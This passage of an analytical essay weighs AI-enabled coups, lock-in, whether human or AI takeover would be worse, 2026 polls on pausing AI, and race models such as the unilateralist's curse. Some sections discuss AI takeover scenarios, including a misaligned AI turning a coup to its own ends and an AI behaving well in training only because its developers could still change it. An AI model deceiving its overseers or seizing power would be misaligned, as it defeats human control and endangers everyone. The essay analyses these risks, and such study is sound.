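The plotters would not have to hold office already. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that hackers or insiders could take control of a country's automated forces. During a period of very fast industrial growth, a leading company might build an army from scratch.

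All of this is a forecast, and parts of it depend on choices that governments can still refuse to make. If a country keeps people in charge of its weapons, those people can disobey orders. Forethought also suggests laws requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, security that limits even senior executives' access, and several suppliers of military AI instead of one. Such rules would protect better against a plot by outsiders than against a government that already controls the inspectors.

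The public could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how replacing human labour and thought with AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If machines supplied nearly all its income, that reason would largely disappear, even if elections continued. Some influence has already moved to a few people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill observed that a handful of people at AI companies decide the character of systems that may make more and more of society's decisions.

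### Whether human rulers would be better than AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans, though he calls the piece a rough research note. His view challenges the assumption that any human ruler would be better than losing control to AI, which might lead some people to accept rule by a few.

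Davidson begins with how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than society can watch a person. But the relevant comparison is between a person and an AI that would seize the world, since most humans and perhaps most AI systems never would. Such a person would probably be unusually narcissistic and ruthless, and might enjoy revenge. Developers would have failed to keep such an AI obedient, but Davidson thinks it might still have learned decent values, since teaching obedience and teaching kindness are partly separate tasks.

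He also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Developers may increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, so a system that took over might fill the future with activity worthless to people. A human dictator who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat others.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, made the more basic objection that an AI's good behaviour during training would reveal little about what it would do with absolute power. A system clever enough to take over would have a reason to behave well whatever it wanted, because its developers could still change it. Several readers concluded that whether human or AI takeover would be worse depends on how hard it is to give AI the intended values. An AI that seized power might be fairly benevolent if this is easy, but if it is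 hard, the AI would probably want something unrelated to human welfare and might kill everyone.

Another reader argued that a human ruler is much less likely to cause extinction, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants to be feared needs people to fear him. The reply was that every ruler so far has needed other people, as Hitler needed supporters, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace nearly everyone with machines he found more agreeable.

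Davidson's case seems weaker than his title suggests, since his best evidence comes from AI systems that people could still retrain or switch off. His case also depends on judging outcomes by how well the winner would use the future's resources. By that standard, an AI that killed every human might still score well if it created a happy civilisation of its own. People who care mainly about those now alive would not accept that trade.

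Letting a small group take control to prevent an AI takeover could also help to cause one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI is misaligned, it could then take over for itself.

### Whether power could be won back

One reader of Davidson's note gave the most important reason to prefer survival under almost any ruler. A terrible regime can change for the better, but "if humans are extinct, that chance is gone forever." Many regimes have changed this way. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government. The security forces did not fire on them, and within a year the state no longer existed.

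Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, explains that history may be a poor guide because AI could weaken most of the forces that have brought down earlier regimes.

| What has ended regimes or changed their values | How advanced AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Medicine could keep them alive indefinitely, or AI systems could imitate them |
| Soldiers and officials disobey | Machines could do their jobs with complete loyalty |
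| New generations want something different | Rulers could design AI systems, and perhaps children, to share their values |
| Inventions upset the existing order | Discoveries would become rarer once people had made most of them |
| Foreign rivals compete or invade | One country could dominate the world, or defence could become much easier than attack |

A ruler could also preserve a whole system of government. He would train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. If its successors' aims began to drift, he could reload the original to check them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that such institutions could pursue fixed values for millions and possibly trillions of years.

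The ruler would not need all of this technology at the start. A government that could hold on for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last realistic chance to remove a government could therefore pass long before its power looked permanent.

None of these technologies exists in the form the argument needs, and MacAskill is not confident that they will arrive. A dictator might also choose to give up power, but citizens would have no way to make him. A democracy could cause lock-in too, if parents or lawmakers used the same methods to impose the moral beliefs of their time on all later generations.

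MacAskill questions whether human extinction would end civilisation for good. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees roughly an even chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space. He thinks this could reduce the value of preventing extinction for the very distant future, perhaps by three-quarters. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and a later civilisation would not make up for the deaths of the people killed.

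Forethought recommends that new institutions expire unless people renew them, so that the power they hold can be taken back. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. An emergency AI authority could have a similar time limit, but the limit would offer little protection if the authority controlled the only force capable of removing it.

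### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how these judgments fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose there are two ways to develop transformative AI. On the closed route a few people decide everything, and the risk of extinction is *a*. On the open route the public takes part, and the risk is *b*. Let a future with broad participation be worth 1, a future without it be worth *q*, and extinction be worth 0. The closed route is better only if

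(1 − *a*) × *q* > 1 − *b*.

If the closed route has a 10 per cent risk and the open route 15 per cent, the closed route is better only if *q* is more than about 0.94, meaning that losing participation reduces the future's value by less than about 6 per cent. If the open route has a 50 per cent risk, *q* need only exceed 0.56. The next table shows how high the open route's risk must be for the closed route to be better, with the closed route's risk kept at 10 per cent.

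| Value of a future without participation (*q*) | The closed route is better if the open route's risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 or less | No risk is high enough |

The last row covers a regime so cruel that extinction would be no worse. Someone who expects wise rulers to do better than the public could instead set *q* above 1, and would then prefer the closed route even if it were slightly more dangerous.

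People will disagree about *q* partly because they measure different things. Many people living under dictatorships today still have lives well worth living, so someone who cares about the next few decades might choose 0.8. Someone who shares MacAskill's hopes for the distant future might choose 0.1, because a ruler who blocked moral progress could prevent nearly all of what humanity might have achieved.

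Each person will also be unsure of their own answer. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the rulers would be benevolent, giving a future worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance that they would be cruel enough to make it worth −1. The average is 0.4, and the open route's risk would have to exceed 64 per cent. A small chance of a monstrous regime can therefore lower the average more than a large chance of a mediocre one. Some people would want to avoid that gamble even more than the average suggests.

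The chance of winning power back, by contrast, strengthens the case for the closed route. If a future without participation is worth 0.5, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the public soon regains control and the future is then worth 1, the average rises to 0.7. The closed route is then better once the open route's risk is above 37 per cent, rather than 55 per cent. The dispute about lock-in matters so much because settling it could change which route is better, even if the danger from AI stays the same.

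The model is also too kind to the open route, because it assumes that participation would last. Voters could lose their influence gradually, or somebody could stage a coup after a democratic start. And the model takes both risks as known. Nobody can reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 15 per cent one, so a claim that secrecy or central control would make AI five points safer is a poor reason to give up something valuable. A claim that it would cut the risk from 50 per cent to 10 would be a much better reason, if there were strong evidence for it. (Whether fewer decision-makers would reduce the risk at all is a separate dispute.)

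Finally, many people value having a say for its own sake. Those who see it as one good among others can lower *q* to reflect what people lose when others decide for them, even under kind and competent rulers. But no value of *q* can capture the view of someone who considers consent a requirement, because she denies that the rulers have a right to choose for her, however well they choose.

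## What the public wants, and how much the answers show

A break-even calculation does not show what people would choose if asked. If most people want caution, preventing extinction and giving the public a say conflict much less.

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and roughly half of adults in several Western countries wanted it to pause. It is much less clear how firmly they held these views and what they would have given up for a slowdown or a pause.

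### The polls of autumn 2026

The main polls were taken after alarming news. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. A few days later, the company's head called for a slowdown.

Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico. It asked whether AI development should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue because it would bring significant benefits. According to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on the poll, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30 and 40 per cent in each country wanted development to continue. Digi24's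 *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, describes majority support for a pause, but these figures are mostly pluralities.

Public First also asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. In each country, 55 to 65 per cent considered it at least "moderate", while 22 to 33 per cent thought it very low or non-existent.

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the American answers by 2024 vote. Seventeen per cent of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but the two groups differed more about what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28, and Trump voters by only 44 to 40. Almost half of Trump voters also said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. But in several of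 the six countries, more people would accept their own country falling behind than would not, if that made development safer.

From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults chosen at random from a standing panel. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that about eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

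On AI, 39 per cent of people trusted neither party, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more. A citizen who wants more caution may therefore not know whom to vote for.

The highest support for a pause came in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent of respondents, including 63 per cent of Republicans, supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

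Later that month the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence itself, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The word "companies" may matter, since some of those opposed might accept a public or international project.

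American opinion had looked similar for some time before September. In February 2026, long before Coxon resigned, 63 per cent already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Three years earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had asked 1,118 Americans about superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures can't show small changes in opinion, but they make it unlikely that the September headlines created the worry.

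### Asia, Africa and Latin America

People elsewhere seem more hopeful. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

The Pew Research Center also surveyed 25 countries in 2025, and Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant* describes widespread worry in those countries, with many people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because a person can like her translation app and still worry about where AI is heading. Neither of these questions mentions superintelligence, so an enthusiastic answer from Lagos or Jakarta would not be consent to build it. But a worldwide vote on a pause might well be closer than an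 American one.

For its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project put forty questions, many about imagined scenarios, to 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages. According to the project's *2024* annual review, more than 75 per cent, across regions and demographic groups, said they were willing to give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to stop any single actor from dominating AI. A similar share preferred international coordination to each country going its own way.

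This is the best sign that people outside the West also care who controls AI, though it concerns concentration of power rather than extinction. It still deserves some caution. The project averaged about 18 participants per country, too few to represent any country, and found them with help from an online survey company, which probably misses people who are poor or rarely online. The project also exists to promote public input. Finally, giving up a health advance is easier in a questionnaire than when a doctor is offering it to your child.

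### What changes with the wording

Americans give very different answers about extinction depending on how pollsters word the question. A 2023 poll, reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), asked whether AI could threaten civilisation. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, summarises an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that asked about a "high risk" of human extinction. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely, as Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

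| What respondents agreed with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (September 2026) | 63% | The Blaze |
| AI could threaten civilisation (May 2023) | 61% | Reuters |
| The risk that AI will destroy humanity is significant, or destruction is almost certain (September 2026) | 37% | The Blaze |
| There is a high risk of human extinction (October 2026) | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
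| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (May–June 2026) | 27% | Jain |

Two-thirds of Americans fear AI may destroy humanity, but two-thirds also don't think the risk is high, so campaigners and their opponents could both truthfully cite a majority. In the ABC poll, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) than of extinction, so someone who wants AI to slow down may be thinking mostly about their job.

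The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, which left almost nobody undecided. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in September, 39 per cent called it negative and only 11 per cent positive. The other half were unsure or did not answer, so many of the "good" answers in the ABC poll, and some of the "bad" ones, may have come from people with no firm view.

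People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a made-up "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered an opinion. Superintelligence doesn't exist either, and few voters have had reason to think about it for long. Some people also hardly read the questions in online surveys. The AI Policy Institute adjusted the results of its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for whether respondents had passed attention checks (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026).

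Survey sponsors can influence answers without lying. The campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults in 2025 whether AI could become dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The next question listed in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76 per cent agreed. If people answered in that order, many may still have had those weapons in mind when they agreed. Companies sponsor surveys too, such as the one of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries that Google commissioned from Ipsos (2026).

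The sponsor's interest probably affects the size of the result more than its direction. News organisations with no bill to promote also find many more Americans who want to slow AI development down than who want to speed it up. But the Data for Progress figure implies that Republicans back a pause by a wide margin, whereas Public First found Trump voters almost evenly split a few days later.

### What people would give up

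Hardly anyone opposes safety when it involves no trade-off, so the most useful questions include one. In two polls, the trade-off was with staying ahead of other countries. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults, in a poll that ended on 20 September, whether safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whether they preferred a careful approach or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Some polls leave many more people undecided than others, so the last column gives the share who chose caution among those who took a side.

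| Question | Price of caution | Cautious | Opposed | Cautious share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies prove AI safe before release? (Demand Progress, registered voters) | None named | 79% | 10% | 89% |
| Would slowing AI down be good? (The Straits Times) | None named | 55% | 13% | 81% |
| Careful approach or rapid progress? (Balara) | Lead over countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
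| Safe development or staying ahead? (The Straits Times) | Lead over the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | 76% |
| Pause or continue? (The Blaze, all Americans) | Significant benefits | 48% | 31% | 61% |

Mentioning a rival hardly reduces support for caution, but mentioning lost benefits seems to reduce it a lot. The benefits may not explain the whole gap, because the questions differ in other ways, and a pause is a stronger measure than a "careful approach". Still, *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (Demand Progress, 2025) reports something similar. In the poll where 79 per cent of voters wanted proof of safety, only 57 per cent wanted more oversight even if it meant slower progress.

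Americans who chose "safe" or "careful" AI development over speed in the questions about rivals may still mind losing to China, since they could have assumed that their country would stay ahead anyway. When CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and the usual preference was to slow down. The United States could slow down and still move faster than China only if China slowed down as well, perhaps under a treaty. The polls don't show which of the two wishes people would drop if China refused.

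The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll presented five versions of the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, and according to Vox, most respondents rejected each one. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also acknowledges the objection that early rules would cede ground to China. But poll respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. A poll could ask a harder question, such as whether people would accept ten more years without a treatment for Alzheimer's disease in return for a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction.

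People also care about AI much less than their answers about extinction suggest. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 1,502 voters conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigned on AI safety. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues.

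Some of these people may not really believe what they told the pollster, or may think of extinction as centuries away. Others may feel helpless, and voters who think they can't stop something have little reason to choose a candidate because of it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, although nearly two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe.

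Actual votes are better evidence of what people will do. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. These voters gave up possible jobs and tax revenue, but many wanted to avoid noise or higher electricity bills. The results show that opposition to AI can win elections, but not whether fear of extinction can.

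### When people hear evidence first

A deliberative poll tries to find out what people would think if they had the time and information to consider a question. The organisers first survey a random sample. They then give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and ask the original questions again. A control group that does not deliberate shows whether opinion was changing anyway.

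Deliberation can make people more willing to pay for something. In the late 1990s, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent after participants learned what each source of power would cost and heard one another's reasons. The subject was far easier than superintelligence, because engineers could estimate the price of wind power fairly reliably.

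Public consultations on AI have mostly covered less dangerous subjects than superintelligence. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people online from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots, including whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations. In 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends working out what they wanted from AI in Europe. Both exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI usefully, but neither measured whether evidence about extinction makes people more or less willing to build a superintelligence.

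Participants' views could change in either direction. One who learns that some leading scientists fear extinction may want a ban, while one who meets a patient hoping for a cure may want to go ahead. The choice of experts could decide the result, because estimates of the risk vary too widely for the briefing papers to give a neutral figure. One remedy would be to give several groups different but defensible sets of experts and compare the groups' conclusions. If all the groups moved in the same direction, that would be much stronger evidence than any poll so far. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that an in-person deliberative poll would cost $1 million to $2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million, amounts a government could easily afford.

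People may not want public opinion to settle everything, either. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans on average wanted 57 per cent of the focus in policy debates about AI to be on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. An assembly that hears from scientists fits that preference rather well. About half of respondents also rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, so general hostility to the technology does not explain their caution.

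### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics who put AI's present harms first, as Lazar and colleagues do, worry that dramatic warnings draw attention away from discrimination, false information and lost jobs. If so, people who heard more about extinction might hold companies less accountable for the harm they already cause.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others saw headlines about its present harms, and others saw headlines about its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained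 their greater concern.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But reading a few headlines is very different from hearing about extinction for years. The critics also have in mind legislators, journalists and donors, whose time and money are limited. A parliament with one week for AI may have to choose between a bill on superintelligence and a bill on biased hiring software, even if voters worry about both.

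### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people from Britain and the United States to make a comparison like Parfit's between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They classed participants who, like Parfit, saw a bigger difference between the two catastrophes than between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

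In one study, some participants compared the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 80 per cent of people with the step from that catastrophe to extinction. Only about 23 per cent of them thought the second step was worse. Most people thought humanity should prevent extinction, but they judged it mainly by the number of deaths. With today's population, the first step would kill about 6.4 billion people and the second another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths will find the first step worse. Other participants saw altered versions of the comparison.

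| Version of the comparison | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% |
| The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody | 47% |
| Participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity will have an extremely good and long future if it survives | 77% |

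People seem to care about the distant future when prompted to think about it, and they care much more if that future will be good. This gives Bostrom some support, since a short reminder doubled the share who agreed with him and Parfit. It supports MacAskill at least as much, because people gave more weight to survival when it led to a better life. A follow-up study could tell participants that the survivors will live under a permanent dictatorship and measure how far the 77 per cent falls.

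### Which claims the findings support

Polls in the West support Bostrom's guess that most people would favour reducing existential risk, at least on the direction of opinion. But few people share the moral reasons that make extinction his overriding priority, so he can't count on them to accept very large sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk. The polls give less support to his worry that a popular movement would make a moratorium last too long. Some voters back a permanent ban on superintelligence, but very few want to stop AI altogether, and many seem open to continuing if the benefits are large enough.

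Those who demand consent can fairly say that American voters have not given it. In three polls between 2023 and 2026, about six in ten opposed building superintelligence or wanted to prevent it, at least for now. Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating a godlike AI, and in the United States the answer seems to be no. People also don't want a few companies to make the decision, but they have not shown that they care enough about making it themselves to let that issue decide their vote.

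Present opinion supports the argument that participation makes survival more likely, because a public veto used today would probably slow the most dangerous work in the United States. The argument is weaker when the public has to apply pressure through ordinary elections. A company has little to fear from voters who rank AI last among 13 issues, and a politician who ignores them may lose nothing. A direct vote on superintelligence would avoid that problem, since people would not have to choose between AI and the price of food. The result could still change, because support for a pause already looks weakest when people have to weigh it against large benefits.

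## Whether more decision-makers mean more or less danger

A direct vote on superintelligence would bring millions of people into a decision that a few companies and governments now make. Whether this would add to the danger depends on what power the new decision-makers gain. Another company that learns to build superintelligence adds to the risk because it could cause a disaster without anyone else's agreement. A law requiring a referendum before a launch would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would let the public refuse a launch without giving any voter the power to carry one out.

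### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories could each launch a system that would be a disaster. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the launch happens about 41 per cent of the time. If three of the five must agree, at least three have to make the same mistake, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

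Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides what happens, and the more people there are, the further from the truth that person's estimate is likely to be. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, to think that a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may follow the same pattern, with the least cautious developer deciding for everyone.

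A sensible actor can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the others. It should estimate the project's value as if everyone else had judged the project harmful, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

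That takes more modesty than most company heads are likely to have, so it is safer to require agreement. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for resuming the research.

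### When agreement protects less

The fall from 41 per cent to under 1 depends on the five laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, there might be a 5 per cent chance that it misses the danger and all five get it wrong together. With each laboratory's overall chance of error still at 10 per cent, the launch happens about 28 per cent of the time if anyone can act alone, and 5 per cent of the time if three must agree. Requiring agreement therefore cuts the risk of disaster by a factor of about five, rather than nearly fifty. Adding voters who trust the same test can't bring the risk below 5 per cent.

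Shared incentives can do even more damage. Five companies that each expect to make a fortune might all vote to launch a system they know is dangerous to others. The obvious remedy is to give a vote to the people who would bear the danger. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three actors able to carry out a project favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to count everyone, but leave the question open. They also point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among companies able to build superintelligence would leave out every company that considered the attempt too reckless.

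National votes would not solve the problem either. If five democracies each held a referendum and any of them could then go ahead, each public would have a say over its own government, but the most optimistic country would still decide for the rest.

Requiring agreement can also block good projects. In the next table, each of the five actors has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any project, harmful or beneficial.

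| Who has to approve | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row describes bodies like the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A veto over launching superintelligence would be very protective, but one over a treaty to restrain it could be disastrous. A majority vote does well in both columns, but only if the decision-makers' errors are independent. A government could also set different rules for the two decisions, such as requiring broad agreement to launch a system but letting a single inspector shut one down.

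Some people doubt that acting alone is a curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on an admission in the original paper that history does not clearly support its advice. Mavericks and dissidents have often done things that most of their contemporaries opposed but later generations welcomed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some extra boldness.

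The historical record of unilateral decisions is a poor guide to extinction because it includes only decisions that humanity survived. It does give a good reason to leave people free to publish unpopular opinions or expose wrongdoing, where others can usually limit the damage if someone turns out to be wrong.

### A race between teams

The curse can arise even when everyone means well. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that also want to win. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

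A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

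*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If it is below 1, doubling either the number of teams or their hostility halves the level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. When *µ* is 1, the most skilled team possible has no bigger advantage than a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

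| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

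More teams can make the race safer. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (with *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5) and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This is because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be estimates of the danger from AI. It assumes that the highest score always wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each team chooses its level of safety once. It also includes no regulator, treaty or public vote. Because the model only covers a race that no outsider can stop, it is a poor argument against giving an outsider the power to stop one.

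### What later models changed

The finding about information has needed the most correction. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the team with the highest score does not always win. They found that two states that know each other's abilities usually run less risk than two that know only their own. States sometimes discover that they are close and cut corners, but they may also discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to study atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

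Knowing what rivals are doing can matter even more than knowing how skilled they are. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms in this position, each of which can stop developing its technology but can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time further progress would be too dangerous even for a firm whose rival stood still. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain.

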